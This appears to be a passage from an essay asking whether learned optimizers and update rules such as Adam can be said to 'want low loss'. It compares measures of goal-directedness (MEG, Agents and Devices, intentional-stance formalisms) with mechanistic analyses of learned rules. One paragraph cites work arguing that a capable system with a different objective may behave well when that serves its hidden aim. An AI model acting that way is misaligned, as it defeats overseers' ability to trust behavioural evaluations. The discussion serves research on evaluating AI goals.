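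Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter requirement, the unity condition, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Under this condition, a goal must unify a range of behaviour that no single mechanistic explanation covers. An animal, for example, seeks food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and no single chemical explanation covers just that range of behaviour. Adam on its own meets the condition poorly, because one short formula covers every update it makes. "It goes downhill" meets it better as a description of all working update rules together, since they have no formula in common. An individual learned rule falls in between, because one network produces all its updates but may have tens of thousands of weights.

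### How noisy a pattern can be

Dennett (1991) made the idea of a predictive pattern more exact in *Real Patterns*. He printed frames of 900 black and white dots in regular bars and flipped some of the dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. He proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than that list. With a quarter of the dots flipped, the bars are still visible, and an ideal code would need about 730 bits. With half of them flipped, even an ideal code would need all 900.

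A pattern can be real and still produce many wrong predictions. Dennett imagined two people who bet on the next dot using different patterns, a simple one with many errors and a complicated one with few. Both can get rich, and which pattern suits a person better depends on how hard calculation is for them and how dangerous mistakes are. His extreme case was a chess-playing machine built inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. The rule predicts every cell perfectly, but the machine would need about ten trillion cells, so predicting its play by thinking about good chess moves saves an enormous amount of work. Adam's formula takes only about a dozen arithmetic operations per parameter, so predicting its updates from "it wants low loss" can save much less.

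The same accounting applies to "it wants low loss". Suppose someone records 1,000 moves of a parameter as up or down, which takes 1,000 bits. If the reader already knows the slopes, and 80 per cent of the moves go downhill with the exceptions scattered at random, 722 bits are enough. Using the goal to predict the moves therefore saves 0.28 bits per move, or 0.19 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

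### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built a measure on Dennett's idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. For a simple choice, it works like this:

1. The experimenter names the decision, the information it depends on, and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it serves the supposed goal.
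2. For every average utility that some way of choosing could reach, the experimenter finds the most random way of choosing that reaches it. This gives a family of imaginary agents with the same goal and every level of competence.
3. In a single decision, these agents choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β·U), where U is the option's expected utility. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option.
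4. The experimenter finds the β that best predicts the real choices, takes the average logarithm of the probability it gave them, and subtracts the same figure for blind guessing.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is the natural logarithm of 2, at which the model also predicts the correct choice with 80 per cent probability. The model's average log probability for the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Doubling the utilities doesn't change MEG, because the best β halves.

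MEG is zero for any outcome that the decision cannot affect. Total MEG grows with the number of decisions, because it measures evidence that the behaviour isn't random, and more decisions can provide more evidence.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent must get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it up a square. MEG fell towards zero as they mixed more random moves into a good policy (a way of choosing actions). They then made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. MEG for the stated goal fell again, even though the policies were optimal, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach the goal.

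The score stayed high when a small neural network searched for the best-fitting utility function. The policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the stated one predicted their behavior better.

### Scoring an update rule

We can apply MEG to an update rule by treating each parameter's move, up or down, as a decision with utility +1 if it goes downhill and −1 if it goes uphill. The arithmetic is then the same as for the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues didn't score any update rules, so the figures below are all hand calculations for a one-parameter quadratic.

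| Rule and situation | Moves that start downhill | MEG per move |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, exact gradient | 100% | 0.69 |
| Gradient descent, noisy gradient, far from the minimum | 80% | 0.19 |
| Gradient descent, noisy gradient, close to the minimum | 54% | 0.003 |
| Adam, exact gradient, first 12 moves | 100% | 0.69 |
| Adam, exact gradient, first 40 moves | 65% | 0.05 |
| Gradient descent with α·c = 2.5, which diverges | 100% | 0.69 |
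| Gradient descent with its minus sign deleted | 0% | 0.69 |
| Adding 0.1 at every step, as often left of the minimum as right | 50% | 0 |

A learned rule would get the same score as a hand-written rule whose steps start downhill equally often. If both always step against the exact gradient, they both score 0.69, and if noise makes both step the wrong way one time in five, they both score 0.19. MEG therefore can't distinguish a learned rule from Adam unless their steps differ in direction.

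The noisy rows use the same set-up as the persistence scores. "Far" is 8.4s from the minimum and "close" is s, where s is again the standard deviation of the noise in each step. Both rows use the same rule, so the difference between them comes entirely from its distance to the minimum. MacDermott and colleagues list as a limitation that two almost identical policies can score very differently if an early difference sends them to different places. A larger learning rate could lower an update rule's score just by bringing it to the noisy region near the minimum sooner.

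Adam drops from 0.69 to 0.05 because it overshoots, moving the parameter uphill on one side of the minimum and then on the other. (Two of the 26 downhill moves cross the minimum and end further from it, so the earlier count of moves towards the minimum was 24.) "It wants low loss" predicts Adam well at first and then little better than chance, although the swings fade and the loss becomes small.

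The last row is reassuring. A rule that adds 0.1 whatever the loss is doing gets no credit for aiming at low loss.

The utility in the table counts every downhill move equally. If the utility is instead the actual reduction in loss, moves on steep slopes count more. For example, suppose a rule updates two parameters, with slopes of 1 and 3, by equal step lengths and gets each direction right 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting agent gets the direction right more often for the steep parameter than for the gentle one, but this rule is equally accurate on both, so the score for the pair falls from 0.39 to 0.32.

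### The size of the step

The diverging row has the top score because every step is in the right direction, even though each one is so long that the loss more than doubles. The score therefore doesn't show whether training will succeed. "It wants low loss" predicts the direction of each step, but whether a run converges, oscillates or diverges depends on how long the steps are.

The decision can also include the size of the step. Suppose a parameter at 0 on the loss (x − 3)² can move by −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the utility is minus the loss after the move. A random guess now has a one in seven chance of being right, so MEG is at most 1.95. The learned rule with α = 0.5 moves by 3 and scores 1.95, while gradient descent with α = 1/6 moves by 1 and scores 0.35. If the only options were up and down, both rules would score 0.69.

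How an experimenter divides up a step matters even more with many parameters. A network with a million parameters makes a million up-or-down moves per step, which can score up to 693,000 nats in total. If the experimenter treats the whole step as one decision that either lowers the loss or doesn't, the maximum is 0.69 nats. Lowering the loss is then an easy goal, like the four-square goal in CliffWorld, because half of all directions lower the loss if the step is short enough. Scoring each parameter separately is too strict, because a rule can lower the loss efficiently while moving many individual parameters uphill. A rule like Muon, which treats a weight matrix as a whole, could score lower for this reason.

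### High scores that mean little

Gradient descent without its minus sign increases the loss, but it scores 0.69 on MEG, the same as the correct version. This happens because MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues note this property and suggest making the score negative when the policy does worse than chance. The rule without the minus sign would then score −0.69. Anyone using MEG to test whether a rule aims at low loss needs this signed version.

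The choice of outcome is harder to fix. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the utility functions are flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when goals are measured over its own actions. The rule that adds 0.1 at every step scores zero for low loss, but 0.69 for the goal of moving right. Adam scores perfectly for the goal of making exactly the moves it makes. They therefore recommend measuring goals over something other than the system's own outputs.

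Even an outcome outside the update rule can be the wrong goal to attribute to it. If gradient descent with a noisy gradient steps in the right direction for the full loss 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19 for lowering that loss. But it always steps against the gradient it received, so it scores 0.69 for lowering the loss on the current batch. On this measure, "it wants low loss on this batch" predicts its steps better than "it wants low loss".

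MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision can influence a target only through some intermediate variables, and those variables block every other connection between the two, the decision is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediates as towards the target. For a fixed loss function, an update influences the loss only through the new parameter values. So if the experimenter allows any utility function, an update rule always scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards certain parameter values as towards low loss. Distinguishing the two goals takes experiments that change which parameter values have low loss.

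### Adding beliefs

The description didn't predict the step size because it contained a goal but hardly any beliefs. Adding beliefs can solve that problem completely, which is a drawback. Suppose an agent knows the slope g and believes the loss is a quadratic with curvature 1/α. That quadratic is lowest at x − α·g, so an agent that wants low loss will move there, which is the gradient descent step. With α = 0.1, "it wants low loss and believes the curvature is 10" predicts every step exactly.

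Adam also fits if we treat it as believing that the slope is m̂ and the curvature is (√v̂ + ε)/α. Any downhill step fits, because dividing the size of the gradient by the length of the step gives a curvature that would make the step ideal. This has the same problem as the lectern example, because we have to calculate the step before we know which belief to attribute.

The belief that the curvature is 10 is also strange, because the rule keeps acting on it despite contrary evidence. On (x − 3)², gradient descent moves from 0 to 0.6 and the slope goes from −6 to −4.8, which shows that the curvature is 2, but the next step is still the right size for a curvature of 10. Adam's implied curvature, the size of the gradient divided by the size of the step, does change, from 60 on the first step to about 54 on the fourth, but only because the gradient shrinks while the steps stay near 0.1. There would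 be a better case for attributing beliefs to a learned rule if its implied curvature approached the true one during a run, which an experimenter could check on quadratics.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) represents a system's supposed beliefs and goals as an imagined environment that sends the system inputs and sometimes produces a success signal it can't see. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of at least one success. The paper proves that every system has some permissible attribution, though it may be trivial, and that the systems that are uniquely optimal for some environment are exactly the deterministic ones. To show that any deterministic system is uniquely optimal for some environment, it uses an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible.

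Adam and a frozen learned rule are each deterministic if they use no random numbers, so each always produces the same steps from the same gradients. For each of them, there is therefore some goal and set of beliefs that would make its behaviour the only right one. The same is true of the rule that adds 0.1. McGregor and colleagues recognise that their framework lacks Dennett's requirement that the stance be more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that limits on memory and reasoning may supply it.

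McGregor and colleagues' account of success does answer one earlier objection, that Adam fails the requirement that a goal-directed process stop at its goal. They show that an agent that can't see whether it has succeeded can rationally act as if it hasn't yet, and so keep going. A rule that goes on stepping after the loss has fallen below some target could be such an agent.

### Agents against devices

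MEG compares a goal with blind guessing. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared it with a mechanical alternative. They describe a "device" directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. They give each kind a prior probability of one half and use Bayes' rule to update it on the observed behaviour:

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

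M_g is the average probability that the possible agents assign to the behaviour, and M_d is the same for the possible devices.

The test case was a triangle moving on a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent headed for one of the balloons, making mistakes at some rate, while a device chose each move based on its last move and the square in front of it. Results are given as negative log probabilities, so lower is better.

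| Behaviour | Cost as device | Cost as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Going straight to the balloon favours the agent explanation over the device explanation by about 900 to 1. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicted the wall-following triangle far better than a desire to avoid walls did. Another triangle changed its target on the way, and it counted as an agent only after Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal. This reduced the agent explanation's score from 92.14 to 30.30 (lower is better), compared with 64.49 for the device explanation.

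Suppose the method is applied to an update rule that makes 20 moves, all downhill, ten where the gradient is positive and ten where it is negative. If the rule is modelled as an agent that wants low loss and has an unknown error rate, the probability of these moves is 1/21. The alternative model is a device, here a table with a separate entry for each sign of the gradient. Both entries have to be learned from the record, so the probability of the moves is 1/121, and the method gives a probability of 0.85 that the rule is an agent. If the device is instead the single instruction "move against the gradient", with an unknown error rate, the probability of the moves is also 1/21. The probability that the rule is an agent then drops to one half, although its behaviour is the same.

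Orseau and colleagues expect this for a thermostat, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. They call the probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge. They contrast the thermostat with the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, where the mechanical description is a long list of weights and the goal is just to win. By that reasoning, the agent description suits a learned optimizer better than it suits Adam, which has a short formula. However, a preference for short descriptions gives the shorter one only a fixed advantage, which a long record of the rule's steps can outweigh.

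### Comparing a policy with random ones

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) asked how much more likely a policy is to come from one way of generating policies than from another. The least goal-directed way is to pick a policy at random. A more goal-directed way is to pick a random reward function and then a nearly optimal policy for it. They also used sparse rewards, which are given in only a few states or transitions, because collecting them should take more planning.

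In artificial problems with ten states and four actions, a classifier learned to distinguish solved policies from random ones. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could still reach. Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B with a loss computed on all the tokens in a text or on only one or ten of them. A classifier trained on the models' activations ranked the three kinds of model in the expected order, even on a second dataset. This shows that training leaves a detectable trace, but a loss on fewer tokens is only an analogy for a goal that takes more planning.

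The ratio is easy to work out for a toy update rule that sees only the sign of the gradient and moves left or right. There are four such rules: move against the gradient, move with it, always move left, and always move right. Choosing a rule at random gives each a probability of 1/4. Randomly choosing a preference for higher or lower loss, and then the best rule for it, gives the two rules that use the gradient a probability of 1/2 each. Dividing the second probability by the first gives those two rules a ratio of 2 and the others 0. Adam's first few moves and those of a learned rule would both get 2, as would those of a rule that increases the loss.

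### Is there a fact of the matter?

All of these scores depended on choices of goals, variables and alternatives. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measurement only shows how well a formal model fits a system.

In one variation on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example, the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so moving at random looks the same as pursuing the hole. Similarly, at the top of the hump in the loss (x² − 1)², going left or right lowers the loss equally, so an update rule's choice of direction there is no evidence of whether it is goal-directed. An experimenter can avoid this problem by starting the rule somewhere else.

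Their argument about granularity is more serious. The same mouse behaviour fits wanting this cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. On a one-parameter quadratic with its minimum at x = 3, an update rule that goes to the minimum fits "low loss", "zero slope" and "x near 3" equally well. Much of a learned rule's run can likewise fit both "low final loss" and "low average loss".

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice after the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become intractable. The same problem would arise with two update rules that train competing networks, but not with a single rule training one network.

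Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the question either. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that many different weights can serve the same goal, but the result shows only that two kinds of classifier failed on raw weights. Xu and Rivera's classifier, which used activations, did find a difference between training methods.

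Dennett has a reply to most of this. He never required a goal to correspond to anything inside the system, so failing to find one in the weights would not affect the pattern in the behaviour. He also accepted that two interpretations of one person can both predict well yet differ on crucial cases, with no deeper fact to decide between them. He still counted both patterns as real, because people could win bets with either. Once an experimenter has fixed the decision, the utility and the situations, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 0.19. "It wants low loss on this batch" and "it wants low loss overall" can both be real patterns in the same run, the first without errors and the second with an error rate of 20 per cent.

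Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no single number measures how goal-directed Adam is, but they allow that the existing measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions. To compare Adam with a learned rule, it is enough to use the same goal, variables and losses for both.

### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Rajcic and Søgaard describe a newer method, proposed by Everitt and colleagues in 2025, that separates ability from willingness. It estimates a system's abilities in controlled tasks, works out the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and compares that with what the system does. This would be fairer to gradient descent than the seven-move calculation, in which the rule scored lower for not jumping to a minimum it had no information about. But an update rule has no effort to hold back. If a frozen rule does worse on a new loss than on the controlled tasks, the natural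 explanation is that its formula suits the new loss less well.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical texts about intent. It grades purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. Purpose is scored from 0 (purely reactive behaviour with no representation of a goal) to 4 (self-directed agency that lasts across contexts). Part of the test is whether a goal survives attempts to redirect it. Adam would presumably get 0 because it follows whatever gradients arrive, although its first moves get the maximum MEG score. Celo2 would probably get 0 as well, since it doesn't receive the loss and would follow a new loss just as readily.

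*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with tests of what a system represents internally. It argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of a system's objective as systems become more capable, because a system with a different objective may behave well when doing so serves that objective. Adam's whole state is two averages per parameter and a step count, so there is nowhere to look for such an objective. VeLO keeps a record of the loss, so researchers could test whether that record changes its steps in ways that a goal of low final loss would predict.

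## The mechanistic description as a rival predictor

Predictions from the hypothesis that a rule "wants low loss" have to be tested against predictions from how the rule works. A short formula describes how Adam works, whereas the complete description of a learned rule is its network weights, which can be used to predict every step but explain little to a reader. Several groups have therefore tried to extract a short description of what the network does.

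### Taking apart a network that receives only gradients

In the founding study, Maheswaranathan and colleagues meta-trained a separate update rule for each of four tasks. The first was a family of random linear regression problems, whose losses are quadratic. The second was the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², a standard test loss with a narrow curved valley. In the third, the rule trained a network of 8,577 parameters to separate two interlocking crescents of points. In the fourth, the only task with noisy gradients, it trained a network of 82,250 parameters to classify handwritten digits.

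Each rule was a GRU, a recurrent network that carries a state from step to step, and its only input was the gradient. The meta-objective was the average training loss over the run. The researchers tuned momentum, Adam and RMSProp (which scales its steps much as Adam does but has no momentum) on the same meta-objective, trying 2,500 random settings for each optimizer on each task. The learned rules scored better on all four tasks. On linear regression, however, momentum was still lowering the loss late in the run. The learned rule scored better there because its loss was lower early on, which counts heavily in an average.

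The researchers then used two tools to find out how the rules worked. The first is the update function, the curve that maps a gradient to a parameter change given the rule's state at that moment. The slope of the curve at zero gradient is the effective learning rate. For gradient descent the curve is a straight line that never changes. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and RMSProp changes its slope.

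The second tool starts from the rule's fixed points, the states in which it stays as long as the gradient doesn't change. Close to a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost linearly, so its state splits into separate directions, or modes, each of which fades at a rate given by a number called its eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 0.9 means that 90 per cent of a disturbance in that direction survives each step, just as 90 per cent of the velocity survives each step in momentum with β = 0.9.

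A one-line rule, invented here as an illustration, shows what these tools can reveal:

h(k+1) = tanh(0.9·h(k) + g(k))

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.1·h(k+1)

The function tanh stays close to its input when the input is small and levels off at −1 and 1. With zero gradient, the only fixed point is h = 0. Near it, tanh makes almost no difference, so the rule is approximately momentum with β = 0.9 and α = 0.1. A gradient of −0.2 produces a first step of 0.0197, compared with 0.02 for momentum. A gradient of −6 produces a step of 0.1, compared with 0.6 for momentum, so the rule also limits large steps. After a long run of large gradients, h is close to 1 or −1 and the effective learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.049. The rule therefore responds less to new gradients after large ones, although no part of the formula is devoted to that.

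### What the four rules turned out to do

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same kinds of behaviour in real learned rules, which have many more state variables. The first was momentum. On three of the tasks, the state always settled at a single fixed point, where one or two modes accounted for most of the rule's behaviour. One rule for linear regression had learned almost nothing but momentum. Its main eigenvalue and learning rate matched the best settings for momentum, and running only that mode reproduced the whole network's behaviour almost exactly. With more meta-training, the rule began to outperform momentum.

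The rules also clipped large gradients softly, as the tanh rule does, and the amount of clipping depended on the task. The linear regression rule stayed mostly in the straight part of its curve relating gradient to step size, while the Rosenbrock rule often reached the flat part. With the digit rule, a very large gradient produced a smaller step than a moderately large one. This pattern appeared in rules meta-trained from different random starts, and the researchers could not explain what it was for.

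Two of the rules, those for linear regression and digits, had learned a schedule. When the researchers supplied a gradient of zero at every step, the state kept changing along directions that don't move the parameters, and the effective learning rate rose and then fell. This part of the rule resembles the clock in the 1943 classification, which runs in an orderly way but not towards a goal. The resemblance is only partial, because the schedule sets how strongly the rule responds to a gradient, while the gradient still determines which way the parameter moves.

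A schedule of this kind can make a rule bad at lowering the loss. Suppose a rule is gradient descent with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and shrinks by a tenth at every step. If the gradient is zero for 50 steps and then becomes −6, the rule moves the parameter by 0.003, compared with 0.6 at the start. Adam in the same situation moves it by 0.071, compared with 0.1 at the start. Someone who predicted the first rule's behavior only from the goal of low loss would have no reason to expect such a small step.

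The fourth mechanism was a new way of adapting the learning rate. The researchers held the gradient constant at a series of values and found the fixed point for each. On three tasks these points lay along an S-shaped curve, with the largest gradients at its two ends, and the effective learning rate fell towards the ends. A run of large gradients pulled the state to a region where the update function was flatter, whereas Adam shortens its steps relative to large gradients by division. The lowest learning rates on the curve were close to the best fixed rate for momentum. The researchers suggested that momentum has to use a rate that is safe for the largest gradient it might meet, whereas the learned rule can speed up when gradients are small. The digit rule again differed, with a whole line of fixed points at zero gradient, and the state's position on that line set the learning rate.

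Finally, the digit rule's learning rates were much lower for biases (the constants added inside each unit) than for weights, and higher in later layers than in earlier ones. The rule received no information about which parameter it was updating, but gradient sizes differed between these groups, so it may have used gradient size to tell them apart. The researchers stress that these patterns are correlations and that the rule may be sorting parameters by something else. They also say they do not fully understand how the separate mechanisms fit together.

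### Turning networks into formulas

A list of mechanisms is not yet a formula that predicts steps. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, tried to get one by symbolic distillation. They recorded a learned rule's inputs and outputs during training runs, then used an evolutionary search to look for fairly simple equations that fitted the record. The inputs covered the latest 20 steps.

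Their first target was an LSTM rule of the kind Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced. One of the resulting formulas contains a step size that shrinks over time, a weighted sum of recent gradients, and an outer function that levels off for large inputs. These correspond to a schedule, momentum and soft clipping, so a different method applied to a different network led to three of the same mechanisms. However, the researchers had included functions that level off among the allowed building blocks, partly because they expected clipping, so this agreement is weaker than it looks.

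For the researchers' best learned rule, the distilled formula reproduced 88 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs (R² = 0.88). When they tested the method on optimizers with known formulas, it recovered gradient descent perfectly, but it recovered Adam, whose formula fits on four lines, with an R² of only 0.89 and some spurious terms. An R² of 0.88 therefore can't show that the learned rule contains anything more complicated than Adam does.

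The distilled formulas also worked as optimizers. On a network slightly larger than those used for meta-training, the best learned rule reached a loss of 0.08 and its formula 0.09. Another rule reached 0.19 and its formula 0.33. After Zheng and colleagues retuned the coefficients of the best formula on a large image classifier, it reached 95.40 per cent accuracy, against 95.31 for the best version of gradient descent in their comparison. The retuning made the formula a new optimizer, so it no longer described the network it came from.

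Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, found that this approach can fail when a rule has many inputs. They distilled several rules learned for reinforcement learning, including OPEN, a learned optimizer that receives the gradient, several running averages of it, and signals such as training time and how inactive a unit has become. With so many inputs, the search produced simple, almost constant formulas that failed as optimizers. They didn't try to distill the recurrent rules, because a window of 20 steps with 19 or 20 inputs each would have needed more than 380 variables, too many for the search to handle.

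They also asked a language model to write update rules as code, starting from a hand-written one. The rule it wrote to replace the recurrent version of OPEN was very similar to Adam. It did better than the learned network in environments outside meta-training, helped by a learning rate tuned for Adam in each environment. This rule is readable and does the same job as OPEN, but it doesn't show how OPEN works.

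Another approach is to search for programs from the beginning, which avoids having to extract a formula afterwards. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) found Lion this way in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. Their evolutionary search began with AdamW written as a short program and repeatedly inserted, deleted or altered a statement, keeping programs that trained small models well. Each search produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs, of which the researchers had to run only a tenth, and the whole effort took about 3,000 TPU days. The best of two million randomly chosen programs was still clearly worse than AdamW.

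The winning program divides a number m by the square root of m², which is a roundabout way of taking the sign of m. This is a small change from Adam's ratio of two running averages. The program also stores a hyperbolic cosine that it never uses. The researchers simplified the program into Lion, which mixes the current gradient with a running average and takes the sign of the result. Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every parameter by the same amount in the direction the sign indicates.

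Lion shows that selecting for good training results can produce a rule whose complete mechanistic description is as short as Adam's. A program's raw length can be misleading, because by the end of a search about 70 per cent of its statements had no effect on its output. The GRU that had learned momentum is a more extreme example, since two numbers, a fading rate and a learning rate, described almost everything it did.

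### Rules learned for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the rule often receives rewards as well, so it has more information than a gradient provides. LPG, the rule in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, has no built-in value function, the estimate of future reward on which most hand-written methods rely. Yet the agents' predictions converged towards an encoding of one, and the rule updated them by bootstrapping, which means correcting each prediction using a later one.

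In DiscoRL, Oh and colleagues found less familiar predictions. These had no assigned meaning at first, but after meta-training they picked out upcoming events over moderate time-scales, such as large rewards and moments when the agent's choice of action would be uncertain. Both findings concern what agents predict when trained by the rule, and they are evidence that it makes agents keep track of reward. This one-sentence description of the mechanism is much less precise than the network. LPG has about 200,000 parameters, and Goldie and colleagues rate networks of this kind as almost completely uninterpretable.

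### The contest on a toy problem

We can compare the descriptions exactly on the one-line tanh rule. Suppose it starts at x = 0 with h = 0 on the loss (x − 3)², and four people try to predict the run. The first has the formula. The second has only the linear analysis near the fixed point, and so believes the rule is momentum. The third has also noticed the clipping, and uses momentum with h limited to the range −1 to 1. The fourth knows only that the rule's goal is low loss.

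| Description | First step | Step on which x reaches or passes 3 | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula (what happens) | 0.10 | 31 | 0.11 |
| Momentum | 0.60 | 4 | 2.13 |
| Momentum with a cap | 0.10 | 30 | 0.18 |
| "It wants low loss" | upwards | no prediction | no prediction |

The fourth person predicts the direction correctly on 32 of the first 35 moves. The three failures come just after x passes 3, when the stored h carries x further uphill. The third person does very well on the approach and less well on the overshoot. The second person correctly analyzes the rule near its fixed point but gets almost everything wrong, because the run begins far from that point. A mechanistic description can thus do worse than expected outside the conditions in which it holds.

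### Accuracy, length, information and reach

The same comparison can be made for real rules, with four kinds of description.

| | Accuracy | Length | Information needed | Reach to new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's formula | every step exactly | a few lines | the gradients | any loss |
| A learned rule's weights | every step exactly | about a thousand numbers to hundreds of thousands | the gradients and any other inputs | any loss |
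| Distilled mechanisms or formula | approximate | a few lines | the gradients, often with elapsed time | uncertain beyond the conditions tested |
| "It wants low loss" | direction, most of the time | one sentence | the loss surface | wherever the rule still works |

A goal description can at best match the mechanistic description's accuracy. Given the gradients, Adam's formula predicts each step exactly, and so do the weights of a frozen learned rule, provided the rule uses no random numbers.

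Length looks like the goal's best chance, since one sentence is much shorter than a network. But a long description pays for itself if it saves enough elsewhere, and a training run offers a great many chances to save. Take the rule of Choi and colleagues, with its 37,389 parameters. At 32 bits each, the weights take about 1.2 million bits to write down. If the record of a run gives each parameter's move to 32 bits, the weights predict all 32, and the goal predicts at best one, the direction. The weights have then repaid their length after about 39,000 moves, and a single training step on a model with a million parameters contains a million. Even if only directions matter and the goal predicts 80 per cent of them, the weights repay their length after about 1.7 million moves, or two steps. (These figures are hand calculations and assume that both predictors have the same gradients.)

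Dennett's main argument for the intentional stance was that it saves effort, but this counts for little here because running even a learned rule takes little computation. Moudgil and colleagues report that training a model takes the same time with the fully learned version of Celo2 as with Adam, because the update is a small part of each training step. Most of the computation goes into the gradient, and predicting even the direction of an update from the goal description also requires the slope of the loss.

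The mechanistic and goal-based descriptions require different information. Someone who has Adam's formula but no gradients can predict only that early steps will be about α long, while someone who knows the loss surface but has never heard of Adam can predict that the parameter will go downhill. Someone with both the formula and the loss surface can simulate the entire run, and knowing the goal adds nothing to that prediction.

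The exact description applies to any problem, but it has to be run again for each one. The goal description gives an immediate prediction, which is wrong whenever the rule fails to generalize. For example, the LSTM rule of Andrychowicz and colleagues failed when the classifier used a different activation function. The description "it wants low loss" would have predicted success, while running the weights on the new gradients would have shown the failure. Distilled formulas are less dependable than the weights for predicting behavior on new problems. Two of the formulas that Goldie and colleagues extracted from optimizers meta-trained on small video games broke down numerically in new environments.

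Reinforcement learning with several agents is a harder test of how far each description's predictions extend. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares the released DiscoRL rule, OPEN and a hand-written method using Adam in cooperative tasks. Each update to one agent changes its teammate's experience, and the teammate's learning then changes the first agent's data. Predicting the outcome from the mechanism would require simulating both learners. The goal description, "It wants high reward", is easier to state, but the reward for an action now depends on what the teammate has learned.

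### A goal description that predicts the size of steps

The goal description has been a weak competitor so far because it contains so little. Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, supply a much stronger version, in which a learning rule is the best policy for an agent travelling across a loss surface that it sees only in part. The agent pays a cost for high loss and another for moving fast, and it discounts future costs at a rate γ. Its total cost, in the simplest case, is

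J = ∫ (|velocity|²/(2η) + k·loss) · e^(−γt) dt

where η plays the part of a learning rate and k weights the loss.

Different assumptions yield different rules. An agent that considers only the next small step and treats the loss as linear does gradient descent. An agent that plans a whole path follows an equation in which velocity persists, which Vastola and colleagues identify with momentum. To derive a rule like Adam, they assume that the agent keeps running estimates of the slope, m, and of how much the gradients vary, V, and uses V as a guide to curvature. If the agent plans far ahead and changes its estimates slowly, the best step is proportional to m/√V. The square root, which had seemed like a flaw in Adam to some researchers, follows from planning ahead.

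This derivation is more informative than inventing a belief to fit each step, as in the previous section, because a few assumptions generate a family of rules. It can also be wrong, and a hand calculation shows two places where it is. For a quadratic loss whose shape the agent knows, the best path shrinks the distance to the minimum smoothly and never crosses it, whatever the values of η, k and γ, but real momentum crossed the minimum of (x − 3)² on the fourth step. The second discrepancy is with Adam. In the derivation, V measures the spread of gradients around their average, while Adam averages the raw squares. On a long, even slope the gradients hardly vary, so V is close to zero and the derived rule takes much longer steps than Adam, whose steps stay at about α. Vastola and colleagues regard Adam's version as an approximation that saves computation.

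Changing what the agent believes can repair both errors. An agent whose estimate of the slope lags behind the truth would overshoot, as momentum does. But momentum's velocity is itself a lagging estimate of the slope, so the repaired goal description now includes the mechanism. Vastola and colleagues offer their framework only as a way to think about why features such as momentum are useful. The framework ignores memory and compute requirements, which matter a great deal when choosing real optimizers.

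### Where the goal description could still win

The goal description is useful to someone who can't inspect the rule. Suppose a company sells training as a service and keeps its optimizer secret. A customer with a simple, bowl-shaped loss can predict that the parameters will end near the bottom, and will probably be right. If the company meta-trains its network again from a different random start, the customer can keep the same prediction, but anyone predicting from the old weights will have to start over because all the weights will be different.

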